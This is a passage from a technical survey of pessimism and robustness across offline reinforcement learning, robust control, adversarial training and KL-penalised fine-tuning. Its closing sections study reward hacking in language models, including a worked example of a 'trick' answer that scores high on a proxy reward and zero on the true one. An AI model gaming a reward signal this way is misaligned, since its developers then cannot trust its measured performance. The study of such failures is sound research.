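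Some of MCQ's lead may come from tuning, because Lyu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task and ran CQL from its published code. In their tests on two datasets, low settings of $\lambda$, which give more weight to the targets for untried actions, made the value estimates far too low and hurt performance. With $\lambda=1$ the method becomes SAC, which fails on most of the datasets, so the milder pessimism was still needed.

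### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, dropped the penalty altogether. Instead of planning for the least favourable model, as a robust planner does, their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average over plausible models:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\text{data})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

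An example with two slot-machine arms shows how a pessimistic learner differs from a Bayesian agent. The first arm pays 1 on half of all pulls, and all the recorded data come from it. Each test lasts 100 pulls. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the pessimistic learner always pulls the first arm. The Bayesian agent's policy takes earlier results into account, so it can try the second arm and return to the first if the second pays less.

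Suppose the agent pulls the second arm ten times and keeps it only if at least six pulls give a reward. If that arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent averages about 0.90 per pull. If it does so 10% of the time, the agent averages about 0.46. The pessimist averages 0.50 in both cases. The possible gain is therefore ten times the possible loss, but only because the agent can learn during use, which a doctor making a single irreversible decision cannot do.

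On the robot tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 networks to predict what happens next and lets one of them generate each simulated run. Without a penalty, the old problem of inflated values returns. NEUBAY reduces it with long simulated runs, since a run of $H$ steps has the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H Q(s_H,a_H).$$

The predicted rewards $\hat r_j$ come from the model, and only the last term depends on the Q-function. With $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 30 in that term adds 29.7 to the target after one step and about 2.3 after 256 steps. But errors in the model can accumulate over a longer run, so NEUBAY ends a run when its networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data.

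This cutoff is itself a form of caution, and tightening it hurt performance. When Ni and colleagues ended runs at the 90th percentile of the disagreement found in the data, the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The runs were so short that the learner again relied on its inflated value estimates.

NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets, five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only three of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On walker2d's medium data, it scored 106.4 and the best earlier method scored 95.5, but on hopper's medium data, it scored 54.2 and the best earlier method scored 110.8. It averaged 80.1 over the 12 D4RL robot datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic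 method. In AntMaze, NEUBAY scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic model-based method.

Comparisons between whole methods mix the effect of pessimism with the effects of many other design choices, so Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. The NeoRL benchmark in the table uses the same three robots but narrower data. The Adroit and AntMaze averages exclude tasks where NEUBAY scored about zero.

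| Penalty strength | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Adroit hand | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowered all four averages and hurt most on low-quality data. However, Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty, which put the penalised versions at a disadvantage. A penalty did help a lot on some datasets. On the hopper's medium data, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, which removes most of the deficit reported above.

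Other pessimistic methods do well in AntMaze, so pessimism as such does not stop a learner from joining recorded runs. This particular penalty may have done so, causing the collapse there. Another possible cause is that the penalty applies at every simulated step, while the reward comes only at the goal. Neither this test nor the comparison of MCQ with CQL isolates blocked joining, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for copying.

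### When new trials become possible

Lyu and colleagues also let their agents continue learning in the simulator for 100,000 steps after offline training. MCQ outperformed CQL and three other methods on all six random and medium-replay datasets. But MCQ usually began this phase with a better policy, so its higher scores alone do not show that it learned faster.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *ANCHOR*. They trained agents offline with CQL, then continued training online with or without its penalty, using only newly collected data either way. Without the penalty, final success was about the same or better on all four tasks. The penalty had been useful offline, when the learner could not check its guesses, but it became a restriction once online data made checking possible.

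Dropping all restraint at once is risky for a different reason. Agents without access to the old data often lost much of their success rate early in online training. Cho and colleagues reduced this collapse with a KL penalty that tied the policy to its pretrained version and faded to zero, plus a small remnant of CQL's penalty. Keeping the KL penalty at full strength also prevented much of the early collapse, but it could limit final success, especially when the pretrained policy was weak. Their bound on the total loss shows why:

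$$\text{loss}\le T_1\Delta_{\text{off}}+C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}+\text{Reg}(T_2).$$

Here $T_1$ is the number of steps with the tie, $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is how far the pretrained policy falls short of the best, $\delta_t$ is how far the policy may move from the pretrained one, and $C$ is a constant. The last term is the loss during the $T_2$ steps after the tie ends. If the pretrained policy is poor, every extra step near it adds a large loss. *ANCHOR* had the best average final success over six tasks, but it failed on one further task where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded.

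*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly sorts cases by whether the pretrained policy or the dataset performs better, and sorts fine-tuning methods by whether they favour stability or the capacity to change. How much the task changes also matters. In the experiments reported in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most pessimistic pretrained policy did best when the online task was unchanged, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. This is compatible with Cho and colleagues' result, because they removed the penalty only after pessimistic pretraining.

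Low value estimates can also persist without any deliberate penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, kept the pretrained policy but trained a new value network just before the online phase. This raised final success on a simulated puzzle task from under 0.4 to about 0.7 for one algorithm, but made little difference on most tasks with human demonstrations. The paper attributes the gains to removing pessimism that the old value network had learned from failed runs. But the new procedure also changed how the policy was pretrained, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from removing that pessimism.

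Conservatism in offline training may make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on recorded preferences at three levels of conservatism, then continued training it online against a learned reward. More conservatism in the first stage led to more damage from reward hacking, measured against correct answers to school mathematics problems. With only three results, this perfect rank correlation would occur by chance one time in six.

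### Does the structure of pessimism matter more than its amount?

The experiments so far mostly treat pessimism as a matter of degree. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount when a policy has to handle new versions of a task. Its main example is an arm with two joints whose hand must reach the centre of a circle. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions on the circle, a quarter turn apart. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so a good policy should also work at every angle in between.

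To isolate the effect of pessimism, they supply the pessimistic values themselves and train a network to reproduce them. Their first theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The true values stay the same under a set of transformations, such as all rotations, and the training versions contain a finite part of that set, such as quarter turns.
- The network is infinitely wide and trains on the situations that the optimal policy meets in the training versions.
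- In each of those situations, a truly best action keeps the highest pessimistic value, by a sufficient margin.
- The pessimistic values are the same in every transformed copy of a situation.

By the theorem, the resulting policy is then optimal in the new versions too, with high probability, however large the pessimism. The proof bounds how much the network's output can change between a training angle and a nearby new one. The best action still ranks highest at the new angle if its margin is larger than twice that change.

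However, the proof has a gap in the step meant to show that the required margin doesn't depend on the amount of pessimism. The bound uses the absolute size of the pessimistic values, which Weltevrede and colleagues replace with that of the true values because pessimistic values are never higher. But a lower value can have a larger absolute size, as −100 does compared with 1. The required margin may therefore grow with the pessimism, and the conclusion follows only if the actual margin grows enough to match.

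The second theorem shows that milder pessimism can generalise worse. Some tasks have two sets of pessimistic values that both give optimal behaviour in training, but only the far more pessimistic set works in the new versions. The proof constructs a task in which one action ends the episode with a reward and two others do nothing. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the idle actions are each worth 0.95, since they only delay the reward. If pessimism subtracts 0.5 from neither idle value at 0°, the first at 90°, both at 180° and the second at 270°, the rewarding action still ranks first at all four angles. But a network that fits this pattern as a rotation gives one idle action a value of about 1.05 at 45°, so the agent there waits forever and earns nothing.

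In this example, the network overestimates an action between the training angles even though none of the training values is too high. Ghasemipour and colleagues found something similar when the penalties in shared targets turned into bonuses. The pessimism is only relatively mild, because the proof works only if it outweighs the network's approximation error. The proof also reuses the faulty step from the first theorem, which must be fixed in the same way.

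The arm experiment gives some support to both claims. Weltevrede and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks on symmetric and asymmetric values and tested them at 100 new angles. The highest possible return is about 1, and each score is a mean over 50 training runs.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: new angles | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: new angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
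| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism of 10 did better at new angles than asymmetric pessimism of 0.1. The asymmetric result at 10 is less informative because the agent had already failed in training. More symmetric pessimism helped because Weltevrede and colleagues subtracted it from the value of every action except the one an already trained agent preferred, which widened that action's lead. A real offline learner does not know in advance which action to exempt.

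They then tested actual offline learning with CQL and with IQL, which estimates values without querying untried actions. Each dataset had only ten runs, all from one shoulder position. They compared no augmentation with two ways of using quarter turns. One added rotated copies to the training data, and the other added a consistency loss that penalises different outputs for a situation and its rotated copy. The table shows mean returns at new angles over 20 training runs.

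| Algorithm and data | No augmentation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of augmentation helped a great deal. For IQL, the consistency loss did much better than rotated copies on the two poorer datasets, but for CQL it was clearly better only on expert data. The IQL scores come from augmenting the policy network. Augmenting only the value network brought no improvement, because the separate policy network chooses the actions and was trained only on the original angle. The experiment shows that building a known symmetry into a policy helps, but it does not test whether the amount of pessimism matters, because Weltevrede and colleagues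 did not vary it while holding the symmetry fixed.

The result applies most directly to tasks whose symmetries the designer knows, such as a robot that should act the same way whichever direction it faces. Hospital records have no obvious symmetry of this kind, because nobody knows a transformation that turns one patient into another with exactly the same best treatment. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simple environment and two algorithms, and that their theory assumes infinitely wide networks. The theorems also assume that the agent already behaves optimally in training. A learner so pessimistic that it copies poor doctors violates that assumption, so symmetry alone would only spread the doctors' mistakes to new patients.

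## Does designing a controller for the worst case cost average performance?

Even a slightly inaccurate model can cause a controller to fail, because each action changes the situation the controller faces next. Small errors may build up until the system becomes unstable, with deviations from the target growing instead of dying away. Certainty equivalence ignores this danger by treating the estimated model as exact. In robust control, the controller is instead designed to work tolerably under every model that is still plausible.

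### A heater of uncertain strength

Suppose a controller has to keep a room at a target temperature. Let $x$ be the current deviation from the target and $u$ the adjustment to the heater. The next deviation is

$$x'=x+bu+w,$$

where $b$ is the heater's strength and $w$ is random noise, such as a draught. The controller follows the rule $u=-kx$, and the gain $k$ determines how strongly it reacts. Each step therefore multiplies the old deviation by $1-bk$ and adds new noise. In the long run, the variance of the deviation, in multiples of the noise variance, is

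$$V=\frac{1}{1-(1-bk)^2}.$$

This formula holds only if $bk$ lies between 0 and 2. At 2 or above, every correction overshoots the target by at least the size of the original deviation, and the variance grows without limit.

Engineers estimate that $b=1$ but cannot rule out any value from 0.5 to 2.5. Certainty equivalence sets $k=1$, which removes the whole deviation in one step if the estimate is right. A robust designer sets $k=2/3$, which minimizes the largest variance by making the variance equal at both ends of the range.

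| True strength $b$ | Variance with $k=1$ | Variance with $k=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | no limit | 1.125 |
| 2.5 | no limit | 1.80 |

If the estimate is exactly right, the robust design's variance is 12.5% higher than the certainty-equivalent design's. If every value in the range is equally likely, the robust design has an average variance of 1.21, while the certainty-equivalent design's average variance is infinite because it is unstable over the top quarter of the range.

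A designer who cared only about this average would choose a gain of about 0.6, which lowers the average to 1.18 but raises the worst case to 1.96. Designing for the worst case therefore worsens average performance by about 2% here. The best gain for the average is even smaller than the robust one, because strong gains perform so badly near the point of instability.

The growth in variance behind the infinite average shows up quickly. With $k=1$ and $b=2.5$, a room that starts exactly on target has a variance of about 2,660 after ten steps. If $b$ must be either 1 or 2.5, the robust gain gives the lower expected variance at the tenth step when the chance of 2.5 exceeds about 1 in 21,000. Engineers who are confident that the chance is smaller do better with $k=1$.

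### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

A gain margin is the factor by which a control's real effect can exceed its assumed effect before the system becomes unstable. If the heater's assumed strength is 1, its gain margin is 2 with $k=1$ and 3 with $k=2/3$.

Some optimal controllers have a large stability margin even though they are not designed to be cautious. A linear-quadratic regulator uses exact measurements of every system variable to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. In continuous time, it keeps the system stable as long as the control's actual strength is more than half of what the design assumed, with no upper limit.

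Most real controllers have only partial and noisy measurements. The standard solution adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from the measurements and a model. The combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

His counterexample has two variables, and the controller measures only one of them:

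$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The dots denote rates of change, $w$ and $v$ are noise, and $y$ is the measurement. The control's real strength is $m$, but the filter and the controller both assume that it is 1. The optimal controller reacts with strength $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$, where $q$ is the penalty on deviations. The optimal filter reacts with strength $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the intensity of the noise $w$. The system can be stable only if

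$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}<m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1$, a control that is 6% stronger or 13% weaker than assumed makes the system unstable. With both values at 10,000, a control 0.01% stronger than assumed makes it unstable. Doyle notes that engineers often raised these values to try to make a design less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive.

The controller has the lowest possible average cost if $m$ is exactly 1, but an infinite cost for values of $m$ that engineers could hardly distinguish from 1. Doyle concluded that designers must check the margin of each LQG design separately. He also suggested designing the filter as if the system had extra noise, which reduces nominal performance somewhat but may increase the margin.

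### Robust design with little data, certainty equivalence with much

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied how to control a system whose model comes from experiments. The system follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ and $u_t$ are now lists of numbers, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The controller can measure $x_t$ exactly. Their procedure has three steps:

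1. Run $N$ experiments with random inputs and fit $A$ and $B$ by least squares.
2. Bound the errors in both estimates, either from theory or by refitting the model to simulated data and seeing how much the estimates vary.
3. Look for the controller with the lowest cost under the worst matrices within those bounds.

The last step is hard to solve exactly, so Dean and colleagues solve a somewhat more conservative approximation. With enough experiments, the resulting controller keeps the system stable with high probability, and its cost exceeds the lowest possible by a fraction of order at most $1/\sqrt N$. In their simulation, certainty equivalence often produced an unstable system even with plenty of data, while the robust procedure found a stable controller after few observations.

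The ranking reverses when the model is accurate. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if both estimated matrices are within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most of order $\varepsilon^2$. The corresponding bound for the robust design is of order $\varepsilon$.

| | Robust design | Certainty equivalence |
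|---|---|---|
| Bound on excess cost, by model error | order $\varepsilon$ | order $\varepsilon^2$ |
| Bound on excess cost, by number of experiments | order $1/\sqrt N$ | order $1/N$ |
| Bound after 100 times as many experiments | one tenth | one hundredth |
| Model error at which the guarantee begins | larger | much smaller |

The heater example shows why the loss grows with the square of the error. With $k=1$ and a true strength of $1+\varepsilon$, the variance is $1/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, or about $1+\varepsilon^2$. A 10% error in the estimate therefore raises the variance by about 1%, and a 1% error raises it by about 0.01%. Gotoh and colleagues used the same flatness around the best decision. This flatness holds only for small errors, and at an error of 100% the variance grows without bound.

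An engineer cannot use these theorems to determine how much data is enough to switch, because their bounds are loose. The bound for certainty equivalence includes the factor $(1 + M)^{15}$, where $M$ is the largest norm among the matrices describing the system and its best controller. If $M$ is 2, this factor is about 14 million, and the guarantee holds only when $\varepsilon$ is below roughly 0.0003, even if every other factor is 1. Mania and colleagues say they preferred a short formula to a tight one. The robust guarantee is also loose, since its main term allows an excess of twice the optimal cost at the largest error it permits.

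Both rates are only upper bounds, so the experiments by Dean and colleagues, which showed the same reversal, are better evidence. They compared a robust procedure that limits the loss of performance with another that only guarantees stability, and the second did better when the model was accurate. Mania and colleagues explain that this second procedure's constraint no longer rules anything out once the error is small, so the procedure returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

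Total loss also grows more slowly with certainty equivalence than with the robust design when a controller keeps learning during use. Suppose the controller adds random exploration with variance $s$ to its actions for $T$ steps. The exploration raises the total loss by about $Ts$ and leaves a model error of about $1/\sqrt{Ts}$. The robust design's total loss is then of order $\sqrt{T/s}+Ts$, which is about $T^{2/3}$ with the best choice of $s$. For certainty equivalence, the total is of order $1/s+Ts$, which is about $\sqrt T$ with the best choice of $s$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the totals are 10,000 for the robust design and 1,000 for certainty equivalence.

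### Learning against an opponent

Calculations like these are rarely possible for walking robots, whose movements are far from linear. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a second agent learn what the worst case is. They treat errors in a simulator as extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force on the robot's foot against its direction of motion. The second agent, the adversary, learns to apply harmful forces of this kind. Training repeats two phases:

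1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed, run both agents together, and update the robot's policy to raise its return.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed, run both agents again, and update the adversary's policy to lower that return.

The adversary pushes the hopper on its foot, the walker on both feet, and the half-cheetah on its torso and feet. The limit on its force determines how cautious the controller becomes, and a limit of zero gives ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task.

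In one experiment, researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, with and without an adversary, then tested them without any disturbance. The policies trained against an adversary had a higher mean return on the half-cheetah, the swimmer, the hopper and the walker. On an easy pendulum task, both methods did equally well.

Pinto and colleagues also sorted the 50 policies by final return and plotted the return at each percentile, so the worst case in these plots is an unlucky training run. Training with an adversary brought large gains on the half-cheetah, swimmer and hopper.

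Their table of returns covers only the best policy from each method, again without disturbance:

| Task | Best policy, ordinary training | Best policy, trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training with an adversary improved the best policy by 7% on the half-cheetah and 8% on the walker, but made it about 1% worse on the swimmer and hopper. Mean return also rose on the swimmer and hopper, so the gain there must have come from the less successful training runs. For the hopper, then, the adversary improves the expected result of a single run but not the best result of 50.

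This gain has a different source from the gains in offline learning. Ordinary training already optimizes for the undisturbed return, in the same simulator used for testing, so an adversary can help only when ordinary training fails to find the best policy. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on the walker produce a stable gait. The adversary's pushes may help by making the robot practise recovering from situations it would otherwise seldom meet.

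The policies trained with an adversary also generally had higher returns when the robot's mass or friction differed from the training values, and when a new adversary learned to attack each finished policy.

### A replication with groups of adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on three of these robots and added two methods that use several adversaries. An existing method trains the robot against adversaries drawn evenly from a population. The paper's own method finds the few adversaries in a group that currently do the most damage and trains the robot on its average return against them. The table shows normalised returns.

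| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Even draw from a population | Worst few of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, worst adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, worst adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
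| Walker, worst adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Dong and colleagues write that adversaries improved undisturbed performance, as in the original experiments, but their results support this only for their own method on two robots. A single adversary changed the undisturbed return by +0.01, −0.05 and −0.01, so the earlier gain almost disappeared. On the walker, the even draw halved the undisturbed return and did not help against the worst adversary. The walker's other undisturbed results had standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.44, so the small differences among them mean little.

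The proposed explanation for the weakness of a single adversary has two parts. A lone adversary may settle on a disturbance much less harmful than the worst one, which leaves the robot unprepared. It may also exploit conditions that would never occur. A helicopter controller trained against physically impossible conditions, for example, has to sacrifice performance in real ones. A group of adversaries searches more widely for harmful disturbances, and averaging over several of them stops one unlikely case from dominating the training. In a further test on the hopper, updating every adversary in the group gave much worse results than updating only the most damaging few.

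### Adversaries that make a policy too cautious

Whether robustness lowers nominal performance can depend on small details of the attack used in training. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker altered their engine commands. One attack's budget tended to concentrate the change on a single command, and the other's spread it more evenly over both. When tested without an attack, ordinary agents and agents trained against the concentrated attack both had a mean reward of 2.21, while agents trained against the spread attack had a mean reward of 1.74.

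Both groups did better under the attack they had trained with than in normal flight. Their rewards rose to 2.39 and 2.00, while those of ordinary agents fell to 0.74 and 0.60. The differences between normal and attacked flight are smaller than the spread of the rewards, but they suggest that the robust agents had learned to fly a spacecraft whose commands an attacker always alters. If so, the loss in normal flight comes from distribution shift, because normal flight was unfamiliar to them.

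Excessive caution is easier to see in *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), which simulated a worm-like robot that controls its front joints while an adversary moves its tail. After training against a full-strength adversary, the robot's performance was about the same at every level of disturbance, but low even under ordinary noise. A robot trained only with ordinary noise did well in that condition and poorly under strong disturbances.

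Kobayashi then limited the adversary automatically. His method predicts the robot's next state with and without knowledge of the disturbance, and weakens the adversary when the accuracy of the two predictions differs by more than a set tolerance. It weakened the adversary more when the adversary controlled more tail joints and could do more harm. The resulting policy lost less performance under strong disturbances than the ordinary policy, and was less cautious than the policy trained against the full-strength adversary. With two tail joints, its shortfalls at three disturbance levels added up to 689 points, compared with 994 with the full-strength adversary and 1,044 with ordinary noise. However, the scores varied a lot between training runs.

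He also trained a real four-legged robot this way for about 80 minutes. It learned to step in the direction of a strong push instead of trying to stand still. He did not train it against a full-strength adversary because that could have damaged it. During earlier debugging, an excessive disturbance had already tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary by having it maximise the robot's total cost divided by the total squared force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. They tested this on one-link and two-link pendulums, with 20 training runs per method.

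Restraining the adversary brought no clear benefit on the one-link pendulum. Without disturbance, the mean cost was 0.61 after ordinary training, 0.59 after training with an unrestrained adversary that pushed the pendulum, and 1.91 with the restrained one, though this last difference was not statistically significant. Two other methods let the adversary interfere with the controller's commands. Their costs without disturbance were 4.24 and 8.17, about 7 and 13 times the cost after ordinary training.

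On the two-link pendulum, where a fall ends the attempt and adds a penalty, the controller trained with the restrained adversary had a cost of 0.08 without disturbances, while ordinary training had about 30 times that cost. Under a constant sideways force of 4, it fell in 8% of attempts, while the five main alternatives fell in 54% to 100%. The advantage did not extend to every change in the system. When Lee and Lee doubled the mass of the upper link and halved that of the lower one, the restrained method's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for one of the methods that interfere with commands.

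Training with random forces instead of an adversary lowered the undisturbed cost on the two-link pendulum to 0.91, well below that of ordinary training. Part of the gain therefore came from varied experience, which doesn't require an adversary. Every attempt starts with the pendulum almost upright, so a controller trained without pushes may learn little about recovering from a large tilt.

### Why image classifiers lose accuracy

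Ordinary training leaves less room for improvement in image classification, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and a wrong answer does not affect the next image. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which alters each training image within a small limit to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. The paper also introduces and tests a relaxed version that protects against most of the permitted changes instead of all of them.

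The table shows the percentage of correct answers on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right for at least 99% of random changes to it.

| Images and training | Unaltered | Under attack | 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
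| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 84.4 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, relaxed | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 94.4 | 2.7 | 89.4 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.2 | 44.9 | 83.8 |
| SVHN, relaxed | 95.0 | 3.1 | 91.7 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2 | 94.5 | 98.3 |
| MNIST, relaxed | 99.3 | 26.0 | 98.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 percentage points and raised it under attack by almost 46. The drop on unaltered images was about 3 points on SVHN and 0.2 on MNIST. The drop also depends on the method. Another form of adversarial training lost only 0.6 points on SVHN and did better under attack.

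Robey and colleagues argue that the set of permitted changes is too large. Adversarial training must guard against every change in the set, including extremely rare ones, and a few of these can account for most of the lost accuracy. The relaxed version supports this, since it kept nearly all the accuracy on unaltered images and did best under random changes on all three collections. It therefore suits a camera with random noise. But on CIFAR-10 it was right less than 1% of the time under attack, because an attacker looks for the rare changes that it ignores.

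A harmful change can be so rare because images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a random change of a given total size usually has only about 1/55 of that size in any one direction. An attacker can instead put all of it in the most harmful direction.

The same paper gives the best robust classifier for a simple case with two bell-shaped classes, which behaves as if an attacker had moved the centre of each class towards the other. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary stays halfway between them, and robustness does not reduce accuracy on unaltered data. If one class is rare, robustness moves the boundary closer to that class's centre. Suppose the rare class makes up 10% of examples, both centres lie 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, and an attacker can move any example by 0.75. Robustness then raises the error on unaltered examples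 from 3.4% to 5.0%, and the share of the rare class that is missed from 22% to 49%.

More data would not remove this loss, because the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of both classes. A shortage of data could also reduce performance, because a robust classifier has to be right throughout the neighbourhood of every example, and learning this can take far more examples than ordinary classification. Theorists have found problems that an ordinary learner can solve with a finite sample but a robust learner cannot solve with any amount of data. Robey and colleagues construct milder cases in which full robustness needs more examples than ordinary learning, while the relaxed version does not. If a shortage of data causes part of the loss on CIFAR-10, a larger training set should recover that part.

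## Does staying close to the starting model improve fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning begins with a model that already works, so developers can be cautious simply by limiting how far training moves it. The usual limit is the KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the expected reward. The resulting objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

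where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A reward one point higher multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 1.6 at $\beta=2$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. It gives a plain answer 90% of the time, and both the reward model's score (the proxy reward) and the true reward are 1. It gives a good answer 9.9% of the time, and both rewards are 2. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it gives a trick answer with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0. The table shows the exact solution at three penalty strengths.

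| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the trick | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 3.96 | 3.74 | 0.51 |

A moderate penalty gives the highest true reward here because the trick was rare to begin with. The penalty discourages answers that the starting model seldom gave, whether or not they are tricks. If the trick and the good answer swapped starting probabilities, the trick's share at $\beta=1$ would be 86%.

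Developers use the penalty to limit reward hacking and to preserve the model's existing skills. Each effect needs separate evidence, because reward hacking and forgetting can each occur without the other. For example, a model trained on a perfect reward can still forget skills.

### True reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how reward hacking grows with optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score as the true reward.

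The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the starting model followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $e$ times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, training can therefore lose the whole gain by going about 7.4 times as far as the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

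Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the penalised models had higher proxy scores at a given distance from the starting model, but no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty thus worked like early stopping. It can beat a run that goes on too long, but in this experiment it did not beat an unpenalised run stopped at its peak gold score. Choosing the best penalty or stopping point requires some measure of true reward, and a single unpenalised run is enough to show how gold score changes with distance.

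Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

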